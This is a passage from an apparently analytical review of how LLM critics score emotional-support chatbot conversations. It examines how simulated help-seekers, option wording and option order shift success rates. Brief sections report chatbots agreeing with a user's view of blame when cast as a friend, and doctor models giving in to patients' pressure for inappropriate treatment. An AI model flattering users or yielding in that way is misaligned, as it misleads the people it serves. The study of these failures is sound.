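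Neither source is simply correct. De Beurs and colleagues point out that patients may make themselves sound better than they are when they talk to an assessor, and that treatment can change how people understand and report their symptoms. In *The clinical global impression scale and the influence of patient or staff perspective*, Forkmann, Scherer and colleagues (2011) collected ratings of 31 depressed inpatients from the therapist, the treatment team and the patients. De Beurs and colleagues describe the agreement between the staff ratings and the patients' depression questionnaires as only moderate.

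If "the Patient feels better" is a statement about feelings, the patient is an obvious person to ask, but a trained observer who has met them will often disagree with their answer. A critic has less information than either. It can't hear a flat voice, phone a relative, or check at a second meeting whether the problem has returned. If "solved" refers to a job or a dispute, even the help-seeker may not know the outcome for weeks.

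### What ESConv's ratings can and can't check

Unlike most test conversations, ESConv includes the help-seekers' own ratings of their distress, though these don't measure whether the problem was solved. The average rating after the chat was 2.14, where 1 is the lowest, so help-seekers typically still felt some distress even after talking to a human supporter. In the critic's terms, that sounds like "feels better".

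It is also unclear whether the one-point drop that Liu and colleagues generally required is meaningful. By Jacobson and Truax's formula, it is reliable only if the standard error of the difference between two ratings (S_diff) is below 0.51. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, their reliability would have to be above 0.87. The full 45-question OQ-45 has a reliability of 0.84 when people retake it after three weeks. A single question asked twice within an hour isn't directly comparable, but it would have to be remarkably precise for a one-point drop to be reliable.

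Researchers could still test the critic directly by running it on the original human chats and comparing its verdicts with the change in each help-seeker's ratings. This would show whether the critic can tell a large improvement from a small one. It would show much less about whether the critic detects failure, because Liu and colleagues left out most of the chats in which the help-seeker didn't improve.

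### When the help-seeker is simulated

The usual test uses a simulated help-seeker, so there is no real person to ask. In PPDPP, the prompt for this simulation adds little to the short case background. It leaves out how severe the distress is, what the person has already tried, and what would fail to convince them. It also includes an instruction to keep each reply to one short sentence.

That instruction probably matters. A person might write that the advice helps a little, that they still haven't told their partner, and that they dread going home. A model limited to one short sentence has to leave some of this out, and if it keeps only the part about the advice helping, the critic never receives the rest. The simulated help-seeker also has no instruction to leave when the conversation isn't helping. Real clients do leave, and in a small survey by Hatfield and colleagues, 7 of 36 psychologists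 named missed appointments as a sign that a client was getting worse.

Deng and colleagues did test their ChatGPT simulator. Two annotators compared its messages with those of an older dialogue model, DialoGPT, and with the original human conversations, and judged which were more natural and which fitted the assigned role better. ChatGPT easily beat DialoGPT. In longer conversations it also did slightly better than the humans. The annotators found ChatGPT more natural in 36% of comparisons and the human in 18%, with the rest tied. On fit to the role, the figures were 33% and 27%. These percentages appear to combine results from counselling, bargaining and Italian lessons.

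The annotators agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.72), but they did not judge whether the simulated help-seeker cheered up at a believable pace. The test would not have caught a model that wrote fluent messages and stayed in character as a frightened employee, but had the employee feel much better after two kind sentences.

Later results suggest that some simulated help-seekers show at least slight improvement too easily. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, nearly every simulated help-seeker on ESConv ended up at least "somewhat better", so that outcome does little to distinguish one supporter from another. Newer simulations don't always end in success, since no conversation succeeded in Zhu and colleagues' GPT-5 set-up, but the critic and the criterion may explain that as well as the help-seeker does. To settle this, someone would have to let people and simulated help-seekers talk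 to the same supporter and compare how their distress ratings change.

Simulation also affects the "problem" half of the scale. In Zhu and colleagues' conversation about two quarrelling friends, the help-seeker model made up both the friends and their agreement to a call. A supporter could therefore move a problem towards "solved" by asking how the plan went, because the model can answer that it went well. Asking a real person the same question would be good practice, but the answer would depend on how the friends reacted.

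### Is a rough measure good enough?

Researchers mostly use these critics to find out which of two chatbots is better, and for that purpose the verdicts don't need to match a clinician's. A critic that overrates chatbots can still rank them correctly if it overrates them all equally. The CGI gives some reason to think that a single, loosely defined rating can be useful. In the Dutch study, its rank correlation with the change in patients' own symptom scores was between 0.61 and 0.64, although its raters had interviewed the patients.

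PPDPP's human evaluation also gives the critic some support, since annotators preferred PPDPP overall, in line with its higher success rates. But the closest look at feelings and problems separately gave a split result. Against Ask-an-Expert, in which a second model advises the supporter, PPDPP won on the helpfulness of its suggestions by 52% to 12% and lost on comforting by 14% to 27%. Deng and colleagues comment that a supporter should help to solve the issue as well as show empathy. Someone who mainly wanted comfort could reasonably choose Ask-an-Expert, but would be led to PPDPP if they compared only success rates.

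The generosity may also be uneven. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model agreed more often with the writer's view of who was to blame or what had caused the trouble, and offered fewer other ways of seeing it. As a therapist, it did the opposite.

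Ninety-four lay raters found the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. A majority of them spotted the agreement in only 18 of the 30 instances where two clinically trained raters both found it. The study doesn't show that the friendlier style does harm, because the lay raters were reading replies to other people's posts, and Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and didn't measure how anyone felt later. Sometimes a person really has been treated badly, and it helps to hear that.

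A simulated help-seeker might well respond warmly to being told that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault. If it did, a critic that relies on the help-seeker's last message could favour a chatbot that agrees over one that asks what the other person might have been thinking. Comparing the two chatbots would not cancel out this bias, because it depends on how they differ.

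## How much does the wording of the options change the verdict?

Researchers have reworded the critic's options several times since 2023, and a conversation that passes under one version can fail under another. The papers that introduced the new versions do not compare them with the old one on the same conversations, so it is unknown how much the rewording changes real verdicts. The closest controlled evidence comes from a different clinical task, in which GPT-5 gave the top score to 22% of top-quality cases, but to 5% when the medical terms were removed from the prompt.

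### Seven levels and no "solved"

Yang and colleagues kept Deng's question, "Has the patient's issue been solved?", but all seven of their answers describe a change in feelings, from "significantly worse" through "same" to "significantly better". The critic therefore no longer has to choose between rating the feelings and rating the problem, although the paper still describes the critic as assessing whether the problem is resolved.

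The new top option, "significantly better", is easier to reach than "solved" because it requires only a clear improvement in how the person feels, yet it also scores 1. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues print, the help-seeker has low self-esteem and has slept badly for several nights. After five messages from the supporter, the help-seeker feels hopeful, finds the conversation reassuring and plans to set aside time for reflection, but has not yet slept any better. The averaged score is 0.8, so at least six of the ten answers must have been "significantly better". A critic that took the original options literally could answer "feels better", and ten such answers would fail the strict threshold.

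The lower part of the scale is stricter than in 2023, when "feels better" covered any improvement and scored 0.5. Yang and colleagues give a barely noticeable improvement only 0.25, well below the threshold. The label "moderately better" also fits its definition poorly, because it is defined as "a small but noticeable improvement", which many people would call slight. A critic that relies on the label could choose a different option from one that relies on the definition.

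The new scores also change how much a doubtful answer lowers the average. "Same" scores 0, while "feels the same" scored −0.5 in PPDPP. Five answers of "significantly better" and five of "same" therefore average exactly 0.5, while five of "solved" and five of "feels the same" average 0.25. But some answers that would have been "feels better" in PPDPP, and so neutral, are now "slightly better" and lower the average, with two of them cancelling one "significantly better".

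Yang and colleagues argue that seven levels help the critic distinguish subtle differences. That is plausible, but they report no comparison with four levels.

### When a plan counts as a solution

Zhu and colleagues kept the original four sentences, lettered them A to D and added rules for choosing between them. The critic should choose D, "solved", if the problem has been resolved or "the patient has realized how to solve the problem". It should choose C, "feels better", if the patient's distress has eased since the previous turn, and A, "feels worse", if the patient's emotional state has worsened since then. B, "feels the same", covers all other cases.

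The rule for D should change some verdicts from failure to success. Someone who leaves with a workable plan but is just as worried would be judged "feels the same" under the original options and "solved" under these. Someone who is more frightened because they now know they must see a doctor fits both D and A, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

This critic's written rules are more lenient about what counts as solved, but GPT-5 seems to have applied them loosely, at least in the conversation about two quarrelling friends that stayed at 0.5 for seven turns. Accepting a script for talking to the friends sounds like realising how to solve the problem, but the score did not rise to 1.

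The comparison with the previous turn doesn't seem to have had much effect either. If GPT-5 chose C each time, the help-seeker's distress should have eased in seven consecutive turns. Yet in one of those turns the help-seeker only promises to contact the friends at the weekend, and in another they are "relieved but still nervous" and ask what to do if the friends' call stalls. "Feels the same" would fit both turns better and would have lowered the score. One conversation can't show how often GPT-5 departs from its instructions, but it is a reason not to assume that a critic applies a definition just because it is in the prompt.

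The printed prompt also repeats the type of emotion where the type of problem should go, apparently by mistake, so the critic would read that the conversation is about "anxiety regarding anxiety". If the experiments used this version, the critic had to work out the problem from the transcript alone.

### Asking whether the conversation helped

*DialogXpert* (Bin Abdur Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) changed the question but kept almost the same answer options. Its critic judges whether the conversation "helped improve the patient's emotional state". The critic also receives a list of the emotions that a language model inferred from earlier turns.

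The answers no longer fit the question. Three of the four begin with "No", including "No, but the patient feels somewhat better". If the patient feels somewhat better, the conversation probably helped, so the natural answer is yes. But the only "Yes" answer is that the patient's emotional issues "have been resolved". A critic that chooses between yes and no first could therefore count partial relief as a full resolution.

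This may have contributed to the paper's success rate of 98.76% on ESConv, after an average of 2.31 turns, but we can't tell from the published results. Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes ends ESConv conversations too early. Their results table also lists the 98.76% next to PPDPP's 84.62% from 2023, which came from a different critic answering a different question.

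For ExTES, a larger collection of emotional-support chats, the critic can still answer "somewhat better", but the published list of option scores omits that answer.

### A yes-or-no flag

In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the judge return 1 after each turn if it has reached "a satisfactory emotional resolution" and 0 otherwise. They also ask for "conservative judgment" in the prompt.

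A binary flag cannot record partial improvement, so someone who feels slightly better gets the same 0 as someone who feels much worse. But it suits bereavement better than "solved" does, because it requires only an emotional resolution.

Most conversations passed even though the prompt included the word "conservative", which should make the judge less likely to return a 1. On 100 scenarios drawn from EmpatheticDialogues, the untrained model Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 88.7%, and the paper's model reached 92.1%. Zhang and colleagues report no version of the prompt without the word, so it is unclear whether it lowered these rates.

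The paper has better evidence on a different kind of rewording, because it also rates the help-seeker's emotional state at the end of each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means neutral or mixed and 4 means mildly positive or reassured. With GPT-5-mini as the supporter, 90.3% of the EmpatheticDialogues conversations reached a "satisfactory emotional resolution", and the average final state was 3.63. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, 78.4% did, but the average was higher, at 4.41. The model that scores better therefore depends on which question the judge answers.

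The two prompts focus the judge on different things, which might explain the reversal. For the flag, the judge evaluates the supporter's reply and rates its empathy in the same output. For the emotional state, it concentrates on the help-seeker's words. GPT-5-mini also had the higher empathy rating (4.47 against 4.06), so a sympathetic reply may have made the judge more likely to give the flag even when the help-seeker's words were lukewarm.

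A judge that followed each prompt literally would sort the same conversations quite differently. In the table, "issue" in the original prompt means the person's problem, and any change in feelings happened in the last turn. "Pass" means that ten identical answers would average more than 0.5 or, for the flag, that the judge returns a 1.

| How the conversation ends | Original four options | Seven levels | Lettered options with rules | Yes-or-no flag |
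|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly calmer, problem remains | feels better | slightly better | feels better | 0 |
| Much calmer, problem remains | feels better | significantly better (pass) | feels better | 1 (pass) |
| Has a workable plan, no calmer | feels the same | same | solved (pass) | 0 |
| Problem solved, feels no better | solved (pass) | same | solved (pass) | 0 |

Only the first conversation gets the same verdict from all four prompts.

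### Why the success rates can't be compared

Published success rates on the ESConv test cases range from 0% to nearly 100%.

| Source | Supporter | Help-seeker and critic | Options | Turn limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT, plain prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | original four | 8 | 76.9% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT with PPDPP | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | original four | 8 | 84.6% |
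| Bin Abdur Rakib and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B with DialogXpert | Qwen2.5 14B | four, new question | 8 | 98.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, untrained | GPT-4o | seven levels | 8 | 30.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B with PPDPP | GPT-4o | seven levels | 8 | 20.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B with PPDPP | GPT-4o | seven levels | 8 | 26.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5, untrained | GPT-5 | lettered, with rules | 10 | 0% |
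| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, several trained versions | GPT-5 | lettered, with rules | 10 | 13.8–40.0% |

The results for the three OpenAI models without extra training fall from 76.9% to 30.8% to 0%, but the table can't show how much of the difference is due to wording. The supporter, the simulated help-seeker, the critic and the wording changed together each time, and Zhu and colleagues also raised the turn limit. They also didn't use a plain prompt for GPT-5, which wrote each message in pieces, choosing a support strategy for each piece and then deciding whether to add another.

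Less visible settings changed too. The prompts of Deng, Yang and Zhu all restrict the critic to one of the listed answers, and Yang and colleagues explicitly rule out an explanation. ChatGPT and GPT-4o therefore had to answer without reasoning first, whereas GPT-5 reasons before its visible reply whatever format the prompt requires. GPT-5's temperature probably also differed, because Yang and colleagues drew their ten answers at 1.1 and Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SycoEval-EM* that GPT-5 models are fixed at 1.0.

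GPT-5 does sometimes answer "solved" when it has the lettered options. In the table, it passed 52 of the 130 conversations held by the best of Zhu's trained models, and a conversation that stays at "feels better" doesn't pass. So the 0% must also be partly due to the untrained supporters' messages or the help-seeker's reactions to them.

PPDPP also kept its advantage over a plain prompt when the set-up changed, although its success rate fell by about 60 points. In 2023, PPDPP had a success rate of 84.6%, against 76.9% for the plain prompt. In Yang's tests, the rates were 20.8% against 6.15% with Llama and 26.9% against 16.9% with Qwen.

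The size of one method's lead over another is less stable. Yang's method beat PPDPP by 14.6 points on ESConv with Qwen2.5 7B. *EmoLLM* tested the same two methods on EmpatheticDialogues with a newer Qwen model and the yes-or-no flag, and they scored 90.8% and 90.2%, a gap of 0.6 points.

Researchers could easily measure the effect of wording by giving one critic the same saved transcripts with each set of options. This would also be cheap, since Zhu and colleagues spent about $800 on commercial models for their whole project, including the simulated conversations and the training data.

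### Changing the prompt and nothing else

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on drawings. In the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven. A human rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave GPT-5 and three other language models a description of all six scores and 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score.

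GPT-5 came within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but most of its errors at the ends of the scale were towards the middle, a pattern known as central tendency. Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, it gave 22 a 5 and 60 a 4. Of the 97 with a human score of 0, it gave 57 a 1. The other models showed the same pattern, and GPT-5 repeated it on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

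Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a scoring habit, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that the human raters had scored 4. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5 could not tell the raters' 4s from their 5s, since it gave a 5 to about a quarter of the 4s and about a fifth of the 5s.

The researchers then removed terms such as "neuropsychology" from the prompt and presented the task as a general rating of image quality, because they suspected that clinical language was making the models cautious. This made the results worse. They also added 30 example drawings with their scores, five for each level, which helped.

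| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error (points) | Human 0s scored 0 | Human 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Clinical terms removed | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |
| Clinical wording with 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |

Both changes mainly affected the top of the scale. Even with the examples, GPT-5 scored about six in ten of the worst drawings too high. The researchers report setting the temperature to 0, though that may have had no effect on GPT-5, whose temperature is fixed at 1.0 according to Peng and colleagues. But with about 100 drawings for each score, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such large changes at the top of the scale.

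Adding worked examples was the only change that clearly helped in the clock test, and none of the counselling prompts discussed above includes any. It would be worth trying a few human-labelled transcripts for each option. Written definitions alone may not be enough, since GPT-5 had a description of every score from the start.

The result for clinical terms is also relevant because most counselling critics are given text about a "Patient" and a "Therapist". Yang and colleagues explain that the words are only illustrative and that their system doesn't provide therapy. A researcher might reasonably replace them with "user" and "chatbot" for accuracy, but the clock experiment suggests that this could change the verdicts.

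Central tendency could also explain some of the scores of exactly 0.5. "Moderately better" in Yang's scale and "feels better" in Zhu's are both one step below the top, like the 4s that GPT-5 gave to accurate clocks. But the help-seekers may have been only somewhat better, and we can't tell without human ratings of those conversations. The near-perfect success rates in other papers suggest that not every critic avoids the top option.

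The effect of a critic's reluctance to answer "solved" depends on whether its answers to the same conversation vary. Suppose 100 conversations all deserve "solved", but the critic answers "solved" only 22% of the time and "feels better" otherwise. If it always gives the same answer to the same conversation, 22 conversations pass the strict threshold. If its ten answers are independent draws, about 92 pass. If it answers "solved" 5% of the time, those numbers fall to 5 and about 40. The 22% and 5% come from clocks, so they only illustrate how a small change in wording could have a large or a modest effect on a success rate.

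The clock experiment did not vary the number of levels or the names of the scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that language-model judges are sensitive to the symbols that stand for each score and to the order of a rubric. Zhu and colleagues labelled the four sentences A to D, which is a change of this kind, but they don't report whether the letters affected the verdicts.

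### Options that judges don't use

A judge may never choose an option added to its prompt. Peng and colleagues simulated emergency consultations in which a patient model pressed a doctor model for a scan, antibiotics or opioids that clinical guidelines advised against. Three language models each chose one of four labels: the doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused inappropriately, or avoided the request. The majority label became the verdict.

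Two physicians independently labelled 95 of the conversations. One chose "avoidance" for 5 of them (5.3%) and the other for 10 (10.5%). The panel of models chose "avoidance" for none, although it closely matched the physicians on whether the doctor had given in.

The instructions defined avoidance as failing to address the request directly or to give clear guidance, so a missing definition can't explain why the panel never chose it. The instructions also gave avoidance priority over either kind of refusal if both could apply. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the label for 7 conversations (7.4%). That share is within the physicians' range, though these were not necessarily the conversations the physicians labelled that way. GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast never used the label, so they outvoted Gemini every time.

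The panel seems to have counted some evasive answers as appropriate refusals. It counted 53 such refusals, while the physicians counted 47 and 42. A doctor model that avoided the question could therefore get credit for handling it well.

A counselling critic that never output "feels worse" would cause a similar problem, because harm would be recorded as "feels the same", which scores half a point more in PPDPP. Averaging couldn't fix this, but it preserves a rare answer better than voting does when the critic gives one. Nine answers of "feels better" and one of "feels worse" average 0.35, whereas a majority vote would return "feels better".

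The three judges also disagreed about the common labels, even though they had the same instructions. GPT-4o mini judged that the doctor had given in during 36.8% of the 95 conversations, and Gemini during 45.3%. They found appropriate refusals in 63.2% and 47.4%, respectively. Changing the judge alone can therefore move a result by about 16 points, so some of the differences between the counselling papers could exist even if they had all used the same options.

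Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues publish how often their critics chose each option, so readers can't tell whether the critics ever chose "worse".

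## How much does the order of the options change the verdict?

No published study seems to have reordered a counselling critic's options to see whether its verdicts change. In other rating tasks, reversing the scale changed between 8.5% and 46% of language models' ratings, depending on the model and the task. Some models choose the first option in a list too often, and others the last. The original counselling prompt lists "solved" last, so the order could raise a chatbot's success rate with one critic and lower it with another.

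### A rating as a multiple-choice question

A critic reads only one conversation, with no rival to compare it with, but it still chooses a score from a written list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this is a multiple-choice question, and that a language model's answer can depend on where each option appears in the list.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied the effect of option order on 20 models using exam questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 60.9% when they moved every correct answer to option D, and rose to 74.2% when they moved every correct answer to C instead. They considered two possible causes: a model may favour a place in the list, such as the last, which is position bias in the strict sense, or it may favour a label, such as the letter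 C, wherever it appears.

To separate the effect of the letters from the effect of position, the researchers first shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. This made little difference. They then removed the letters and had GPT-3.5-turbo write out its chosen answer in full. Its bias, measured as the standard deviation of its accuracy across the possible positions of the correct answer, fell from 5.5 percentage points to 1.0, so most of its bias came from the letters. Some other models, such as Llama 30B, still clearly preferred certain positions.

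This is mildly reassuring about the 2023 critic, because Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 four sentences without letter labels. In the exam tests, each letter was correct a quarter of the time, but GPT-3.5-turbo chose C for 32.3% of the questions and D for 19.6%. Zhu and colleagues added letters to the sentences, and the same bias would favour "feels better" (C) over "solved" (D). But their critic was GPT-5, which may have a different bias or none.

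A model can favour an option because of its position and because of its letter. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* describes an experiment that randomised the order and the letters separately. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and the letter B over C 74% of the time. An unbiased model would make each choice 50% of the time.

Order seems to matter most when two options fit about equally well. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) suggested this in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, after noticing that many of the affected questions had near-synonyms among their answers, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern in 41 open-weight models, whose answers changed mainly when the two leading options had similar probabilities.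 For a counselling critic, these close cases would often be conversations on the border between "feels better" and "solved", and under the strict threshold the verdict depends on which side of that border a conversation falls.

### How often answers change, and in which direction

Ok and colleagues separate two things that a single measure of bias mixes up. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model's choice changes when the options move. The positional skew is how unevenly those changing answers fall on the places in the list. If every option appears equally often in every place, then:

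unevenness over all answers = flip rate × positional skew

Unevenness and skew are both standard deviations of the positions' shares. Questions where the model picks the same option in every order add nothing to the unevenness, because that option appears in every position equally often.

The share of answers that fall on each position doesn't show how many verdicts depend on the order of the options. Suppose a critic chooses among four options, and the order affects its answer for 20 of 100 conversations. If 55% of those 20 answers fall on the last position and the other 80 answers are spread evenly, the last position gets 31% of all answers instead of 25%. It would also get 31% if the order affected 40 conversations and 40% of those answers fell on the last position, but twice as many verdicts would then depend on the order. Preferences for different positions can also cancel out, so that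 each position gets 25% even though many verdicts would change if the options were reordered.

### Six judges and ten orderings

Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The judges rated 2,816 chat replies, stories and news summaries from four datasets. For each item, the prompt described five scores and asked the judge to write feedback before choosing one.

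Every judge rated every item under ten orderings of the scores. Five come from repeatedly moving the first score in 1-2-3-4-5 to the end, and the other five come from doing the same with 5-4-3-2-1. Each score and its description therefore appear twice in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would choose each position 20% of the time, even if it gave every text a 4.

The table shows how often each judge chose the options in the first and last positions when it rated news summaries. The other columns give Cramér's V for scales with two, three, five and nine levels. Cramér's V measures position bias from 0 (the judge chose all positions equally often) to 1 (it always chose the same position).

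| Judge | First place | Last place | V, 2 levels | V, 3 levels | V, 5 levels | V, 9 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.168 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.158 |
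| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.114 | 0.220 |

On all four datasets, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option listed too often, Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often, and GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often. Larger models aren't necessarily less biased, since the larger GPT-OSS model showed less bias than the smaller one but the larger Gemma model showed more on the five-point scale.

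With two levels, V is the difference between the two positions' shares, so Gemma-3-27B's 0.172 corresponds to a split of about 59% to 41%. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five levels, though GPT-OSS-20B had its strongest bias at five. Xu and colleagues did not test the four levels used in the original counselling prompt or the seven that Yang and colleagues use, so these results don't directly show how biased judges would be with either.

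### When the best text changes

The order of the options also affected which text ranked first. In three of the datasets, each prompt had four competing texts. Xu and colleagues ranked these texts once by their average score over the ten orderings and once by their average score over ten readings in the standard order. The top-ranked text differed for between 15% and 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

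For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was between 21% and 38%, even though it chose all the positions about equally often. Xu and colleagues explain that rankings depend on how much the scores of individual texts vary, as well as on the average direction of the bias. Some of the new winners may also have been tied for first before. At temperature 0, ten readings in the same order give nearly the same whole number each time, so two texts can easily tie. Averaging over different orders produces fractions that break the tie.

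Reordering detectably raised the judges' correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 comparisons and detectably lowered it in none. The comparisons used the two datasets that include human ratings, and each compared ten balanced orderings with ten readings in the standard order. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on news summaries. Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering helps mainly when a judge is strongly biased, though Gemma-3-12B, which is fairly biased, gained 0.035 on the summaries and nothing on the stories.

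A judge can be consistently wrong. Ok and colleagues found that combining each order of the options with its reverse made answers more stable, but partly because models settled on the same wrong option.

### Temperature and instructions

Xu and colleagues also tested whether changing the temperature or the reasoning effort would reduce the bias. The bias was about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Sampling ten answers from a counselling critic with the same prompt therefore averages out random variation but doesn't remove a preference for one position. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-OSS-20B became less biased on stories when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, then slightly more biased again at high.

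Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on the bias, and describing the scores in a paragraph instead of a list made it about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, helped most, reducing the bias by about a third.

When a judge gives several ratings in one answer, the order of the criteria can also change the scores. Xu and colleagues changed the order in which a prompt listed criteria such as coherence and relevance, and the scores shifted in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in the average score for one criterion was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The judge in *EmoLLM* rates empathy in the same output as its yes-or-no flag, so it could have this problem even though the flag has no list of levels.

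### Closed and newer models

Xu and colleagues did not test the latest closed models. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges, including GPT-4o, that scored answers from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Most changes were by one point. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed nearly as many of GPT-4o's scores (18% to 20%) as reversing the list did.

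Reversing the usual ascending order of the options raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584 on one dataset and from 0.553 to 0.575 on another.

Li and colleagues advise against a random order because it tended to make the judges less accurate. The apparent conflict with Xu's result may arise because Li's judges gave each score after reading one scrambled list, while Xu and colleagues averaged each score over ten scrambled lists. A single scrambled list may confuse a judge or favour an option by chance, and averaging over several reduces that risk. Even in Li's experiment, GPT-4o agreed slightly better with the human scores when the list was random than when it was ascending.

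The best evidence for 2026 models comes from *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Ten models sorted 200 film-review sentences into five numbered categories, from very negative to very positive. Reversing the numbering, so that 1 meant very positive, changed 8.5% of GPT-5.4's answers and up to 19.5% of other models' answers. The reversal changed both the order of the list and the meaning of each number, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

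Some of these answers might have changed even if the numbering had stayed the same. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5.4 gave a different answer for 5% of the sentences when given the same prompt twice, and for 10% when the researchers reversed the numbering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 0% and 10.5%. For four of the ten models, reversing the numbering did not have a clearly larger effect than this random variation.

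Wang and colleagues also found that the share of answers that depended on the numbering fell by 17 percentage points when the small model Qwen3-8B had two categories instead of five. Xu's judges, by contrast, mostly favoured one position more strongly when there were only two levels. These results are compatible, because a model with fewer options may change its answer less often but favour the same position more strongly when it does.

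The order of the 25 labelled example sentences in the prompts also affected the answers. Between 10% and 33% of answers changed at least once across several orders. Researchers who add human-labelled transcripts to a counselling critic's prompt would therefore need to check whether the order of the transcripts affects its verdicts.

Not all newer models favour the last option. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions about videos, GPT-5.6 Sol had no clear preference for the first option but chose the last one too rarely. A critic with the same bias would choose "solved" too rarely in the original prompt, where it is the last option.

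Two experiments are closer to counselling in subject, but their models answered questionnaires as imaginary people rather than judging conversations. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) used the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four answers each, from no symptom to severe. When the severe answers came first, the depression scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell far enough to change the severity category, while Qwen's rose slightly. Reordering the answers also changed their numbers, so GPT-4o mini and Llama may have favoured later answers, higher numbers or both. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the answer scales of survey questions moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and models tended to choose later options.

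### Reordering the counselling options

Xu's method needs only eight orderings for a critic with four options. The first four start from the original order and repeatedly move the first option to the end. The other four do the same with the reversed order.

| Ordering | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | worse | same | better | solved |
| 2 | same | better | solved | worse |
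| 3 | better | solved | worse | same |
| 4 | solved | worse | same | better |
| 5 (reversed) | solved | better | same | worse |
| 6 | better | same | worse | solved |
| 7 | same | worse | solved | better |
| 8 | worse | solved | better | same |

Each option appears twice in each place across the eight orderings. The first four orderings would be enough to put each option in each place equally often, but "better" comes before "solved" in three of them. Across all eight, "better" comes before "solved" in four.

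The original order lists "solved" last, so a model that tends to pick the last option would favour it. If this tendency raised the chance of each answer being "solved" from 5% to 10%, and every other answer was "feels better", a single check would pass 65% of the time instead of 40%, because one "solved" among ten answers is enough to exceed the strict threshold.

A doubling is near the upper end of what the other rating tasks suggest. Xu and colleagues estimated how much each position adds to an option's chances, apart from the option's content and any general preference for a particular score. For Gemma-3-27B, moving an option from an average position to one that is a standard deviation more favourable multiplies its odds by e^0.72, or about 2, which would raise a 5% chance to almost 10%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the factor is only e^0.15, or about 1.16, which would raise 5% to 5.8% and the chance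 of passing one check from 40% to 45%. Xu and colleagues did not apply their estimates to counselling, where a critic's preference for certain positions might be quite different.

Raising the chance of a "solved" answer from 5% to 10% barely changes the result over eight checks, because the conversation passes at least one of them about 98% of the time or more in both cases. The order of the options matters more when "solved" answers are rarer. If their chance rose from 1% to 2%, the conversation would pass at least one check 80% of the time instead of 55%.

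A preference for the first option would favour "feels worse", and one "feels worse" answer cancels out three "solved" answers. Suppose a critic answers "solved" 10% of the time and "feels better" otherwise, so that 65% of single checks pass. If "feels worse" replaced "feels better" in 5% of its answers, the pass rate would fall to about 40%. Such a shift may be less likely than one between "feels better" and "solved", since order mainly affects choices between options that fit about equally well, and few conversations should fit "feels worse" and "solved" equally well.

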